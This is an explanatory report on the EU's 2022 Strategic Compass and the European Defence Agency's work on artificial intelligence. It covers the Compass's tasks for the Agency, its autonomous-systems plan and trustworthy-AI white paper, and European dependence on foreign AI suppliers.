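# The EU Strategic Compass of 2022 and the European Defence Agency's work on artificial intelligence

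## The Strategic Compass, the European Defence Agency and the tasks that pass between them

The Strategic Compass for Security and Defence (the Compass) is the European Union governments' plan for their joint work on security and defence up to 2030, adopted on 21 March 2022. It combines an assessment of the threats to Europe with a long list of actions, many with deadlines, ranging from troop deployments to satellites and partnerships with other countries. In the chapter on military equipment and technology, the governments listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that are changing warfare and set several tasks involving the European Defence Agency (EDA, or the Agency), through which EU countries cooperate on military research, development and procurement.

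In June 2020, the Member States' defence ministers instructed the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief (then Josep Borrell), and his diplomatic staff in the European External Action Service (EEAS) to draw up the Strategic Compass. The Union had never drawn up a comprehensive list of the dangers it faced, so the work began with a common threat analysis, finished in 2020. The governments committed to reviewing it at least every three years.

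Borrell presented a first draft of the Compass in November 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, less than four weeks before the Compass was adopted, and the drafters had to rewrite it. In the foreword to the published version, the EEAS's *A Strategic Compass for Security and Defence*, Borrell conceded that Europe was in more danger than people had thought when the first draft appeared. The passages on Russia changed most. Tóthová (2026), in *New European security strategy*, a briefing for the European Parliament, recalls that the EU's Global Strategy of 2016 had still treated Russia as a partner for "selective engagement". The Compass describes Russia's conduct as a long-term and direct threat to European security. The proposed measures changed less, and the best known, a rapid deployment force of up to 5,000 troops, was already in the November draft.

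The plan has four parts. "Act" covers the EU's missions abroad, the deployment force and the command structures behind them. "Secure" covers intelligence, cyberattacks, disinformation and access to space, the seas and the air. "Invest" covers defence spending, equipment, innovation and dependence on foreign suppliers. "Partner" covers relations with NATO, the United Nations and individual countries. Tóthová counts 81 actions across the four parts to be delivered by 2030, most of them by 2025.

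### A promise between governments

Borrell admitted that most earlier EU strategies had "come and gone". He said the Compass was different because it had concrete actions, deadlines and follow-up, and because the Member States, by approving the text, had taken ownership of it and committed themselves to carrying it out.

The document has only the force of that political commitment. No court can enforce it, and a government that misses a date faces no penalty. Its adoption did not release any money either. The governments stated in a footnote that their pledge to invest more through EU funds did not prejudge the next long-term EU budget. By contrast, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which the EU adopted in May 2025, is a regulation with binding rules, and it lets the EU lend Member States up to €150 billion for defence purchases.

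A text like the Compass influences policy indirectly, if at all. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, expects the EU security strategy now in preparation to have no legal force but to provide the rationale for later laws. Something similar may have happened after 2022. In the Compass, governments promised to work on new ways of financing joint purchases by mid-2023, and in October 2023 the EU adopted a law, known as EDIRPA, that provided €300 million to support such purchases. But it is hard to tell how much the Compass contributed, because EU leaders meeting at Versailles had called for a stronger defence industry ten days before ministers adopted it, and the war in Ukraine was depleting national stockpiles in any case.

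The follow-up that Borrell mentioned is an annual progress report. The High Representative writes it in consultation with the Commission and the EDA, and the heads of state and government are meant to use it when they give political guidance. It has an obvious weakness as a check on delivery, because the High Representative is responsible for much of the work under review and also heads the Agency. The fourth-anniversary edition, the EEAS's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (2026), came out in June 2026 and found that "many of the original objectives have been met". It reviews the four parts in prose and contains no tally of the 81 actions.

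By 2026, the EU had a mixed record of meeting the deadlines set in the 2022 Strategic Compass. The deployment force reached full operational capability on time, in May 2025. Governments had also promised to substantially reduce their worst gaps in "strategic enablers" by 2025. These are capabilities on which every other operation depends, such as heavy transport aircraft, satellite links and reconnaissance. In June 2026 the EEAS still listed enablers among the most pressing shortfalls. New commitments under Permanent Structured Cooperation, the framework in which groups of Member States run joint military projects, were also due in 2025, but the review that should produce them was unfinished a year later.

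### The Agency and the money

The Member States founded the EDA in 2004, eighteen years before the Compass, as an intergovernmental body that answers to them and not to the European Commission. Their defence ministers sit on the Steering Board, which makes the Agency's decisions. All 27 Member States have belonged to the Agency since Denmark joined in 2023. The High Representative, currently Borrell's successor Kaja Kallas, heads the Agency and chairs the board. The High Representative is also a Vice-President of the Commission, so the post is the only office the two institutions share.

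The Agency has no power over national research budgets. Its staff look for needs that several countries share, draw up common priorities and help groups of willing governments set up projects. Those governments pay for the projects, so funding depends on defence ministries choosing to spend money jointly rather than at home.

Most of the EU's money for joint defence research is in the European Defence Fund (EDF), which the Commission has run since 2021. Companies and research institutes from several countries apply together in annual calls, and the winners receive grants from the EU budget. The Fund is set up this way partly because the EU treaties bar the common budget from paying for military operations but allow the Commission to spend on research and industrial competitiveness. This also has a practical advantage. Once governments have settled the long-term budget, the Fund has money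 for seven years and, unlike the Agency, does not have to collect contributions for each project.

By June 2026, according to the EEAS, the Fund had allocated more than €6 billion to 225 projects over six annual programmes. The Agency's research portfolio came to €1.4 billion, spread over more than 280 projects. About two thirds of the Fund goes to developing equipment, up to prototypes and testing, so the gap in research funding alone is much smaller than the totals suggest. On the other hand, the Agency's figure is cumulative, while the Fund reached its total in six rounds. The Agency also manages 42 of the Fund's projects, worth over €300 million. Even so, when the governments gave the Agency tasks on new technology in 2022, it had less money for such work than the Fund did.

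### What the governments asked for

The "Invest" chapter mentions the Agency often, but the commitments vary widely in firmness. The table lists each task on innovation and technology that mentions the Agency, and one on investment gaps, which concerns spending but divides the work in the same way. In the chapter, "we" means the Union and its Member States.

| Task | Who acts | Verb in the text | Date | New in 2022? |
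|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Innovation Hub inside the EDA | Member States, in partnership with the Commission | "establish" | 2022 | Yes |
| Action Plan on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies | EDA | "contribute" (to spotting dependencies) | None | No, the EDA's own plan |
| Overarching Strategic Research Agenda | Member States | "boost" research "on the basis of" it | From 2022 | No, existing EDA work |
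| Key Strategic Activities | Member States | "build on" | From 2022 | No, existing EDA work |
| Coordinated EU approach to critical technologies | Member States with the Commission and the EDA | "work together" on developing | From 2022 | Yes, as an aim |
| EU Defence Innovation Scheme | Commission, "in coordination with" the EDA | "develop" | None | Yes, but in the Commission |
| Analysis of defence investment gaps | Commission, "in coordination with" the EDA | "put forward" | Mid-May 2022 | Yes, a single document |

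Of these, only the hub added anything to the Agency itself. Ministers opened it in May 2022. The Compass does not specify the hub's size, staff or budget. It leaves the hub's "parameters" to be set within the Agency's own framework, which in practice meant by the same ministers meeting in a different formation.

The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda is the EDA's list of agreed priorities for defence research. Key Strategic Activities is its method for identifying the skills, technologies and production capacity that Europe's defence industry must keep. Like the action plan on emerging technologies, both existed before 2022 and would have continued without the Compass. Naming them in a text that 27 governments adopted may have strengthened the Agency's position when it asked those governments for data or money. That effect is plausible but would be difficult to show, and it is much weaker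 than an instruction to do something new.

The Defence Innovation Scheme does involve new activity, but the Commission drafts it and controls the money, while the Agency is consulted. The analysis of investment gaps followed the same pattern but had a firm deadline, which the Commission and the High Representative met on 18 May 2022. It is hard to say what would count as completing the coordinated approach to critical technologies.

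Some of the tasks are dated "as of 2022", which gives a start date but no deadline. Only two tasks have deadlines, the hub and the gap analysis, and both deadlines fell in 2022, the year the Compass was adopted. The chapter contains no dated technology task for the Agency from 2023 onwards, so a progress report written in 2026 has very little to measure the Agency against. None of the tasks is specifically about artificial intelligence. The nearest link is in the passage on Key Strategic Activities, which comes straight after a list of critical dependencies that includes AI.

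### Where the Compass stands in late 2026

In 2022, soon after the Compass was adopted, Nick Witney, the Agency's first chief executive, wrote for the European Council on Foreign Relations that it was already obsolete. Much in the text supports him. The threat analysis behind it predates Russia's invasion of Ukraine by more than a year. Its flagship force of 5,000 troops is meant for crises outside the Union and would make little difference in a war with Russia. The Compass leaves collective defence to NATO. Kallas partly echoed Witney's view in her foreword to the 2026 report, where she wrote that the Compass reflects Europe's security needs "at that time".

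Borrell replied, in effect, that the Compass had never been the sole answer to the war and had to cover the full range of threats over a decade. The EU institutions also still treat it as a live document. In January 2026 the European Parliament called for its revision, and in March EU leaders asked ministers to update its assessment of threats. The 2026 report still arranges its recommendations under Act, Secure, Invest and Partner. Witney's argument is stronger on the defence of European territory. His criticism applies less to the technology tasks, because a research agenda or an innovation hub is useful whether the next emergency is in the Sahel or on the Polish border. Those tasks suffer from a lack of dates and money, which the invasion did not cause.

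Later documents have added to the Compass without repealing it, just as the Compass, by Tóthová's account, supplemented the Global Strategy of 2016 without replacing it. In March 2025 the Commission and the High Representative published a White Paper on European defence, tied to a plan to unlock up to €800 billion in extra defence investment. In October 2025 they added the Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030, which sets milestones for closing gaps in nine priority areas, including "cyber, AI and electronic warfare". Groups of countries lead the work in each area, and the EDA supports them. These instructions are more recent than those in the Compass and have far larger sums attached, so they probably account for more of the Agency's current day-to-day work.

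They have also reopened the question of who is in charge. According to *Defence* (2025), an analysis by the French research institute IRIS, the national leaders who met on 23 October 2025 did not approve the Commission's roadmap and called instead for a stronger EDA. IRIS judged this a win for the governments. In June 2026 the EEAS reported that the Member States were guiding a "reinforcement process" at the Agency. It is uncertain whether the roadmap's own targets will hold. In November 2026 Euronews' *Europe's rearmament faces a reality check, leaked EU document reveals* (2026) described a leaked paper according to which the readiness plans were at risk despite record defence spending.

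The Compass's final chapter called for the High Representative to propose a possible revision, based on a new threat analysis in 2025. In January 2026, however, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a new European Security Strategy, and her spokesman promised it within six months, as Agence Europe's *European Commission gives itself six months to present a new global security* (2026) reported. Kallas has since confirmed that the revised threat analysis, which was meant for renewing the Compass, will inform the new strategy.

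The six months passed without the strategy being published. In July Tóthová expected it in the third quarter, and in September Speck still expected it "soon" in *What the European Security Strategy Should Be About?*. There was no sign of a published text by early November 2026, and its publication since then is unconfirmed, so it remains unclear what the new strategy will mean for the Compass. The EEAS seems to expect the two to coexist, since it wrote in June of meeting the new situation "through the Strategic Compass and other documents", including the coming strategy.

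Who writes the new strategy may matter a great deal to the Agency. The High Representative and the EEAS led the work on the Compass. This time, Tóthová reports, the EEAS's intelligence centre has prepared the threat assessment, while the Commission leads on the rest, including the implementation plan. She thinks the strategy is likely to cover defence innovation, and she expects the drafters to draw on the defence industry roadmap that the Commission presented in November 2025.

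## Artificial intelligence as an emerging and disruptive technology

Defence planners use the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) for technologies that are still maturing and could change how wars are fought. A technology can be emerging without being very disruptive, such as a new fibre that makes body armour slightly lighter. Disruptive technologies also need not be new, as cheap drones have shown by continuing to change how the war in Ukraine is fought.

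The Compass uses the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies" alongside "critical technologies" and "dual-use technologies", and defines none of them. A critical technology is one that defence needs and may have trouble obtaining. Ordinary computer chips are critical, though engineers have made them for decades. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and can be as ordinary as a machine tool. EU export-control law uses the term in the same way. AI fits all three descriptions, so it appears in different parts of the Compass for different reasons.

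The word "emerging" already described AI only loosely in 2022. In CDE Almería's *Artificial intelligence joint quest for future defence applications*, Panagiotis Kikiras, then head of the EDA's technology and innovation unit, said that AI was "not new for the defence world". He said that people had had expectations of AI since the end of the Second World War and that many of the predictions had faded away.

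### The four mentions of AI in the Compass

The EEAS edition of the Strategic Compass is more than sixty pages long and mentions artificial intelligence four times, three of them in the "Invest" chapter.

In the passage on the cyber domain, the governments undertook to "develop and make intensive use of new technologies", notably quantum computing, AI and big data. They wanted to give their armed forces an advantage in cyber operations and in "information superiority", which means knowing more than the opponent, and sooner. The list of actions at the end of the chapter does not repeat this commitment. Its item on cyber is about connecting capabilities and supporting military transport.

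The Compass next mentions AI at the start of a list of EDTs that "are re-shaping military affairs and defence markets". It is followed by quantum computing, advanced propulsion, bio- and nanotechnology, and "new materials and industrial capacities". Industrial capacities are not technologies, which suggests that the list is meant to illustrate EDTs rather than define them. The sentence describes a trend and contains no commitment on AI.

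The third mention of artificial intelligence is in a list of critical dependencies, where the concern is who supplies the technology. It comes after semiconductors, cloud and edge technologies, and quantum computing.

The remaining mention of AI is in the "Act" chapter. The governments promised to agree on a revised plan for military mobility, the movement of troops and equipment across borders, by the end of 2022. They wanted the plan to cover "the use of artificial intelligence", along with digitalisation, cyber resilience, and air and sea lift. This is the only action with a deadline in the Compass that includes AI.

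The wording of the Compass gives little support to the common claim that it made AI a priority for European defence. "Such as" or "notably" introduces each list of technologies, so the items are examples. AI comes first in one list and last in another, and it is absent from the executive summary and from the objectives of the "Invest" chapter. A few pages before the lists, the governments did set priorities for joint equipment work, committing themselves to six agreed areas, including a main battle tank, soldier systems and a patrol ship. They made no comparable commitment for any emerging technology.

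Two weeks after the Strategic Compass was adopted, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, published *Will the Strategic Compass be a game-changer for EU security and defence?* (2022). The paper credits the governments with taking digital threats seriously but objects that the text "does not list which technologies are crucial for European security". The Compass mentions quantum computing several times, but the paper considers this focus too narrow because quantum sensing and advanced encryption also matter.

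The governments could reply that ranking technologies was a job for the EDA's planning tools, and that the Compass refers readers to them. This reply has some merit, because a ranking negotiated by 27 governments in early 2022 would soon have been outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and few defence ministries had been planning for language models. But the reply is valid only if the EDA's tools do rank technologies.

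### AI in the Agency's planning tools

Judging by its name, the EDA's Action Plan on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies is the most promising tool, but the governments mentioned it only once and gave neither its date nor its contents. No public text seems to be readily available, so it is unclear what the plan required on AI, and outsiders cannot use it to answer the EPC's objection.

The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA) rests on the work of the Capability Technology Groups, or CapTechs, in which national experts meet researchers and companies to propose projects. According to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2022*, these groups were working through 143 technology roadmaps that year. There are now 15 groups, covering subjects such as missiles, radar, naval systems and materials. None is dedicated to AI, although AI has its own chapter in the agenda's technology taxonomy.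 In practice, then, the agenda treats AI as a component of other technologies, and a project on AI for missiles goes to the missile group.

The Agency began reviewing the research agenda in 2022, the same year as the Compass, but cited broader changes on the battlefield and in capability planning, funding and technology. An update in 2025 tied the agenda more closely to the armed forces' long-term needs.

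The Capability Development Plan (CDP) lists what Member States agree their forces must be able to do. It included AI well before the Compass. Around 2018, the EUISS, the EU's security research institute, noted that the plan at the time listed AI as a future "strategic enabler". Defence ministers approved the current version on 14 November 2023, as reported in Agence Europe's *European ministers approve 2023 Capability Development Plan* (2023). Of its 22 priorities, 14 belong to the five military domains (land, air, sea, space and cyberspace) and eight are enablers and "force multipliers" that serve all five.

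The 22 priorities are military abilities, such as integrated air and missile defence. AI is not one of them, but it is a means to many of them. The Agency's list of what the priorities require from autonomous systems includes drone swarms, underwater vehicles that deal with mines, vehicles that evacuate the wounded, and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets.

The tools therefore only partly answer the EPC. Ministers ranked military needs but not technologies. This is a defensible way to plan, because a navy that has to clear mines should not care whether the solution counts as AI. But the ranking gives little help to a research ministry that has money for AI and must choose between, say, image recognition and planning software.

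EU leaders later named AI as one of nine priority areas for defence, which the 2025 readiness roadmap covers. The Agency has since turned towards these areas. Its chief executive, André Denk, wrote in *Countdown to 2030* (2026), an issue of the EDA's magazine European Defence Matters, that the Agency's capability work was designed to advance all nine. There is a better case for saying that AI became an EU defence priority in 2025 than in 2022.

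### Work on AI that predates the Compass

The Agency's interest in AI predates the Compass. Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues (2020), writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, noted that several Member States had called for more cooperation on AI in defence during Finland's presidency of the Council in 2019. By then or soon afterwards, Kikiras's unit was working on a common set of AI terms. Common terms are useful because ministries that mean different things by "autonomous" can't easily write a joint requirement.

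The Agency also prepared an action plan for AI. Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence* described an online meeting of more than 230 participants from 20 Member States, held while the EDA was still developing the plan and an accompanying research agenda. The meeting probably took place in 2020. If so, the Agency's main work on AI was under way well over a year before ministers adopted the Compass, and it led directly to the later work on trustworthy AI.

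### The plan for autonomous systems

The Agency's largest AI-related plan since 2022 is about machines that act with little human control. Member States asked for the plan and approved it on 11 January 2024, according to the European Defence Agency's brochure *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024). AI is one of several "enabling technologies" in the plan, along with communication networks and modular designs that let new parts work with old equipment.

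The plan has three phases of about five years each and three strands of work that run in parallel:

- improving single uncrewed vehicles and the way people work with them;
- getting several machines to cooperate;
- combining crewed and uncrewed systems across land, sea and air, with machines that are close to fully autonomous.

Its first large projects are meant to produce swarms for surveillance and for logistics, and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems that deliver "joint fires" (coordinated strikes). The target for each is technology readiness level 6, at which engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions but have no product an army could buy yet.

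The third strand excludes lethal autonomous weapons, but how much this rules out depends on the definition of such weapons. The same plan covers joint fires, and the goals it takes from the CDP include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The exclusion would presumably cover loitering munitions that attack without a soldier's approval but not those that wait for it, although the two might run nearly the same software.

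The Agency's reasons for the plan include the Compass, the lessons of the war in Ukraine, and the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence, in which governments compare their military plans. It calls the CDP priorities the "primary driver", which seems right, since the plan's detailed goals come from the CDP, while the Compass calls for advanced technology in general terms.

### The white paper on trustworthy AI

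A commander who receives a recommendation from an AI system needs some basis for deciding whether to rely on it. EU law offers little help, because the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, published on 9 May 2025, attempts to describe what that basis should be.

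A working group of volunteers wrote the paper. Of the 16 named authors, ten work for companies, including Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra. Three come from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the EDA. Companies that build military AI know where it fails, which makes the engineering chapters more useful, but they also have an interest in what certification will cost them. The group called the paper "food for thought" and said it places no obligation on Member States. The recommendations are meant to inform a second version of the Agency's AI action plan.

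The authors describe trustworthy military AI as AI that gives commanders, soldiers and policymakers confidence by working predictably, securely and ethically in complex and changing conditions. To make this testable, they break it down into 45 properties. Some, such as accuracy, explainability and freedom from bias, are familiar from civilian AI. "Controllability" means a person can intervene to change what the system is doing. "Data completeness" means the data sufficiently cover the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

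The properties have a place in a proposed buying process:

1. The ministry writes the properties it needs into the technical specification.
2. Before the design is final, engineers assess what could go wrong and link each risk to one or more properties that they can measure.
3. They build countermeasures into the design.
4. Trials show how well the countermeasures work.
5. The people responsible decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

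This is ordinary safety engineering adapted to systems that learn from data, and it is probably the most useful part of the paper. The list of properties is less convincing because several of them, such as reliability and dependability, overlap heavily. Others, such as energy efficiency or whether AI extends what a system can do, may matter to a buyer but have little to do with trust.

The definition of robustness is also too strong. It requires a system to keep up its performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do, as the authors' own example shows. An AI model on a fighter aircraft has learned to recognise anti-aircraft missile batteries, but the enemy covers the batteries with vegetation overnight and the model stops detecting them. Engineers would have to retrain it before the next mission, but repeating the full approval process could take longer than the air force can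 wait. The authors conclude that militaries and certification bodies need a new, faster way to approve updates, and that they will have to give up some assurance of safety to meet the needs of the mission, though the authors don't claim to have settled how much.

The paper ends with 14 recommendations to Member States and EU defence organisations. These include a European repository of AI risks in defence, a shared framework for managing them, test facilities, a plan for military AI standards, and a standard way to evaluate generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The paper also recommends relying more on checks while a system is running, because tests before deployment cannot cover everything an enemy might do. According to the paper, most existing work on trustworthy AI covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and defence also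 needs standards for systems that learn by trial and error.

### AI projects in 2025

The AI projects in the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* are mostly studies and early tests. After a 2024 project on AI in wargaming, the Agency's innovation hub tested AI that helps officers make decisions in air and missile defence. A contractor is assessing how AI could change air combat, the first task under a wider contract on emerging and disruptive technologies and air superiority. The missile experts are studying AI in munitions. The simulation group has started a project that uses AI to prototype a stealth drone and a study of AI for forecasting weather on Earth and in space. A study of generative AI for defence was still to come.

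Like the research agenda, these projects spread AI across many fields. The work is also modest in scale. Studies can help ministries decide what to buy or develop, but most of these projects are several stages of development away from equipment that soldiers use.

### Ethics and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The governments devoted two sentences of the "Invest" chapter to the ethics of new military technology. They promised to work with all partners "to promote the relevant ethical and legal standards" and called cooperation in the United Nations essential, especially for common norms in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, which is probably why the governments referred to it, although the Compass does not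 mention autonomous weapons.

These sentences can hardly be read as a mandate for trustworthy AI, because they give the EDA no task and don't specify which standards are relevant. The promise is mainly about getting other countries to respect international norms. Earlier in the same paragraph, the governments complain that competitors use strategic technologies and data without doing so. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues had asked whether the EU could and should take a more concerted position on the responsible military use of AI. The Compass did little to answer that question two years later.

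The promise to promote standards abroad could be read more generously as implying work like the white paper, since the Union can hardly promote standards that it has not worked out at home. Elsewhere in the Compass, the governments also committed themselves to international humanitarian law, which applies to an attack whether or not software helped to plan it. But the white paper does not depend on this argument. Its introduction places the work under the Agency's own AI action plan, mentions the influence of the AI Act, and does not refer to the Compass.

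### Three systems under the Compass's wording

A European army in 2026 might use a model that recognises targets in drone footage, a program that plans supply convoys, and a general language model that staff officers use to summarise reports and draft orders. All three can count as EDTs because the governments wrote "artificial intelligence" without defining or qualifying it, but the other parts of the text that apply to each system differ.

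The target-recognition model is the clearest case of a disruptive technology, because it can shorten the time between seeing something and firing at it. The sentences on ethics also matter most for this system. The model is an aid to human judgement if a person checks each identification and decides whether to shoot. If it is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, it falls within the scope of the discussions under the CCW. The Compass contains no rule for distinguishing these cases and sets no limit on how often the model may be wrong.

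Of the three, the convoy planner has the clearest basis in the text. If it helps to move forces across European borders, it matches the passage on military mobility, which sets a deadline. But it may not count as AI. The white paper uses the AI Act's definition, which excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people, as many logistics programs do. The Compass has no definition, so a ministry could call the same program AI when it applies for innovation money and ordinary software when someone asks about safeguards.

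The language model fits the governments' wish to make better use of civilian technology in defence, and it might serve "information superiority" if it helps officers get through reports faster. The CCW does not obviously apply to a drafting tool, but the same model could both summarise intelligence and suggest targets with no change to the software. An assessment limited to the first use would miss the second, which is a good reason to evaluate generative AI separately, as the white paper proposes.

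## Technological sovereignty and dependence on foreign suppliers

The governments wrote in the opening paragraph of the Compass's "Invest" chapter that they needed "technological sovereignty in some critical technology areas" and had to reduce strategic dependencies in others. They took this wording almost word for word from the European Commission's *Roadmap on critical technologies for security and defence* (2022), published five weeks earlier. They did not define either term or say which technologies belong in which group.

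Technological sovereignty is the ability to develop, use and maintain a critical technology without needing an outside supplier's consent. A strategic dependency is reliance on a non-EU source for something that defence needs and could not quickly replace. Self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home, is not necessary for sovereignty or for avoiding strategic dependencies. An army that buys standard batteries from firms in ten countries is not self-sufficient, but it has no strategic dependency because it can switch sellers within days. A factory in Europe may still be badly dependent if it cannot run without one foreign machine.

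"Strategic autonomy" is a broader term for the EU's ability to act on its own in security and defence, which requires troops, headquarters and agreement among governments as well as technology. The Commission prefers "open strategic autonomy", meaning that the EU protects its essential security interests while continuing to trade and do research with partners. It also conceded in the Roadmap that "no single country can achieve full technological sovereignty in a technology domain", which helps to explain why the formula covers only "some" areas.

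### The argument for acting jointly

The Commission and the governments argued, roughly, that rivals were investing heavily in critical technologies and that foreign suppliers could cut Europe off or attach conditions to what they sold. They said European countries could not close the gap by spending separately and should therefore develop such technologies together from the outset.

The Commission relied on two preliminary case studies, one of semiconductors and one of autonomous systems, including AI. It found that some competitors built defence needs into civilian research more systematically than the EU, spent heavily on their own industries and sometimes bought companies abroad. EU governments together spent €2.5 billion on defence innovation, or 1.2% of their defence budgets, below the 2% target the EDA had set about 15 years earlier. The Commission judged that the EU was behind in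 skills, data, hardware and testing for AI in autonomous systems.

This investment does not obviously harm Europe. Much of it is American, and European forces can buy the results, often for less than developing the same thing themselves. However, the Commission pointed out in a footnote that most partners keep their defence research programmes closed to EU companies. Europeans can therefore buy the products but have little say in their design and learn less about how they work. That is tolerable as long as the sellers keep selling, so whether the investment harms Europe depends heavily on how secure the supply is.

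More evidence about dependence on foreign suppliers has emerged since 2022. In spring 2025 the Trump administration withheld satellite data from Ukrainian forces to press Ukraine into negotiations with Russia, as the German research institute SWP recounts in *European Autonomy in Space*. An October brief from ICDS (2026), a defence research centre in Tallinn, points to restrictions that limited foreign access to advanced American AI models in June 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

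European ministries have reason to plan for a cut-off even if they think it unlikely. A government can gain leverage from the threat alone, as the American government did over Ukraine. It may also restrict exports for reasons that have little to do with the customer, such as keeping technology from China. NATO members may be less exposed than Ukraine, which is outside the alliance, and American companies would lose a large market if their government cut off its allies. The Commission also noted that other countries depend on the EU, and that trade in both directions can make supply more stable.

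The claim about fragmented spending is harder to assess. The European Court of Auditors (2026) blames years of underinvestment and too little cooperation for Europe's "strong dependence on non-European suppliers", among other weaknesses. The Commission says each government sets its own requirements, so companies sell into small national markets and struggle to finance research themselves. Yet several buyers with different ideas can also encourage innovation, and one large country can often decide faster than 27. National budgets have grown considerably since 2022, which might make coordination less necessary, but the EU's readiness plans are still at risk, according to the leaked paper that Euronews described. The evidence shows that fragmentation wastes money, but not that joint spending would be enough to catch up with the United States or China.

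Cost is the most serious objection to the conclusion. If an ally already sells a good product, a European version means paying for development again, and soldiers may have to wait years for something worse. The reply is that duplication is a form of insurance, worth paying for where the armed forces would need a replacement and finding one would take a long time. This argument supports sovereignty in a few areas, as the formula does, but someone has to choose them. It also doesn't help much with language models, where American firms already lead and joint action "from the outset" is no longer possible.

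The Compass leaves collective defence to NATO, whose members include 23 of the 27 EU countries. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, has been moving the alliance's command structure into the public cloud, which is computing capacity that a commercial provider rents to many customers. Fiott and Calcara (2025) want NATO to build a network of linked clouds from several providers, with shared standards and easier procurement. If NATO does this well, a separate EU system could be expensive and make it harder to work together.

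The Compass notes that each country has a single set of forces, which it can use for the EU, NATO or its own purposes. Better European technology would therefore also strengthen NATO, provided that it works with allied systems. The Commission also planned to cooperate with NATO on new technology while avoiding new dependencies. These aims conflict whenever the easiest way to connect with American forces is to buy American equipment.

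Coordination has nevertheless had wide political support. In May 2023 the European Parliament backed a joint approach by 520 votes to 76, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for a coordinated EU-wide strategic approach to critical technologies*. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society and advises the EU, had endorsed the Commission's plan by 165 votes to 1 in July 2022 in its *Roadmap on security and defence technologies* (2022). Jan Pie, one of the two members responsible for that opinion, was also secretary general of the European defence industry's association. He had welcomed the plan as a step towards "an appropriate level of technological sovereignty" in Science|Business' *Commission makes overture to open the way for more dual-use defence research*. The industry knows its supply chains better than most officials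 do, but its companies also stand to receive much of the money.

### Who identifies a dependency and who can act on it

EU leaders asked the Commission for the Roadmap in February 2021. In it, the Commission invited the governments to commit themselves, in the Compass, to a coordinated approach to critical technologies, and they did so in nearly the same words. One of the Compass's few seemingly new aims in this field was therefore a Commission proposal.

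The Commission's main instrument is the Observatory on Critical Technologies, which it announced a year before the Compass. Its staff study technologies and their supply chains to find gaps and their causes, and discuss the findings with national experts who can handle classified information. Under the Roadmap, the Commission was to give governments a classified report by the end of 2022 and another every two years. It would then draw up a plan for each technology, and agree with governments on the most urgent gaps and on which EU or national programmes should address them.

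Little of this work is public. In June 2026 the EEAS reported that the Commission had issued two technology roadmaps in 2025 and would present classified reports that month on three new technologies, which it did not name. The secrecy is understandable, because a list of Europe's weak points would help an adversary, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether AI is on the list or whether any dependency has shrunk since 2022.

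The European Defence Agency has its own method, which starts from military needs. Member States agreed on the current version in October 2020. According to the Agency's *Key Strategic Activities*, staff pick topics from the priorities that Member States have already agreed, draft a report on each one, consult ministries and industry associations, and submit the final version to the Steering Board. Each report describes the companies in a field, the skills and technologies for which reliance on outsiders could limit the EU's freedom of action, and the EU funds that might help. One report covers AI and big data.

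The two instruments overlap, and the Commission promised to take the Agency's work into account to avoid duplication. Neither lets anyone stop a ministry from buying from a foreign supplier. The Commission can steer EU money towards a gap, for example through the European Defence Fund, while the Agency can only suggest targets for that funding. Defence ministries make the purchases, and in its long-term review the European Defence Agency (2024) insisted that they "must remain firmly in control" of identifying military priorities.

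Member States define "critical technology" differently, according to the articles in IRIS's *Critical Technologies and Industrial Capabilities*. The Commission was still working out what "criticality" meant when it published the Roadmap.

Investment screening is the only powerful tool, because it lets a government examine a foreign investor's purchase of a company and block the deal or set conditions if it threatens security. An EU framework for sharing information about such deals has operated since October 2020, but the country where the company is located makes the decision. When the Commission published the Roadmap, 18 Member States had a screening system and six more were preparing one. In the Compass, the governments called for systems in all 27 "as early as possible".

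The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2025 on a revised law that would make screening compulsory and extend it to investments within the EU. The EEAS expected the law to be adopted in the second half of 2026. Screening can prevent a foreign takeover of a promising European AI company, but it does not affect a ministry's decision to use American software, which is the more common way for a dependency to arise.

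### An American model in an American-owned cloud

Suppose a European army has a command system that collects reports from soldiers, drones and satellites, summarises them and suggests where to send forces. A European company wrote the software, but the system relies on a language model from an American developer. The model runs in a European data centre owned by an American cloud company.

In its October brief, ICDS divides AI into three layers, with infrastructure and data at the bottom, models in the middle and applications on top. It concludes that strategic autonomy requires "control over, or uninterrupted access to, all three". In this example only the application is European. Even American defence companies do not always build every layer themselves. ICDS cites Anduril, which has partnered with OpenAI on software for countering drones, although both companies answer to the same government.

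The intellectual property is divided in a similar way. The European company owns the application, the ministry owns its data if it negotiated the contract well, and the American developer keeps the model. If engineers have trained the model further on military data, the contract may give the ministry rights to the result, but those rights are worth little without permission to run the original. In the Compass, the governments wanted to preserve "intellectual property in the EU". Doing so would protect the application but give the ministry no control over the model.

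If a foreign supplier withdraws, whether a ministry's AI system keeps working depends mainly on who controls the computers it runs on. If the application sends each request to the developer's service, the developer can end access immediately. A copy of the model in an American-owned data centre is only somewhat safer, because the data centre's owner may have to obey American law even when the servers are in Europe. The Commission counted such extraterritorial rules among the weaknesses of the EU's defence sector. A copy on the ministry's own servers would probably keep running, but without updates, and the licence might no longer allow its use.

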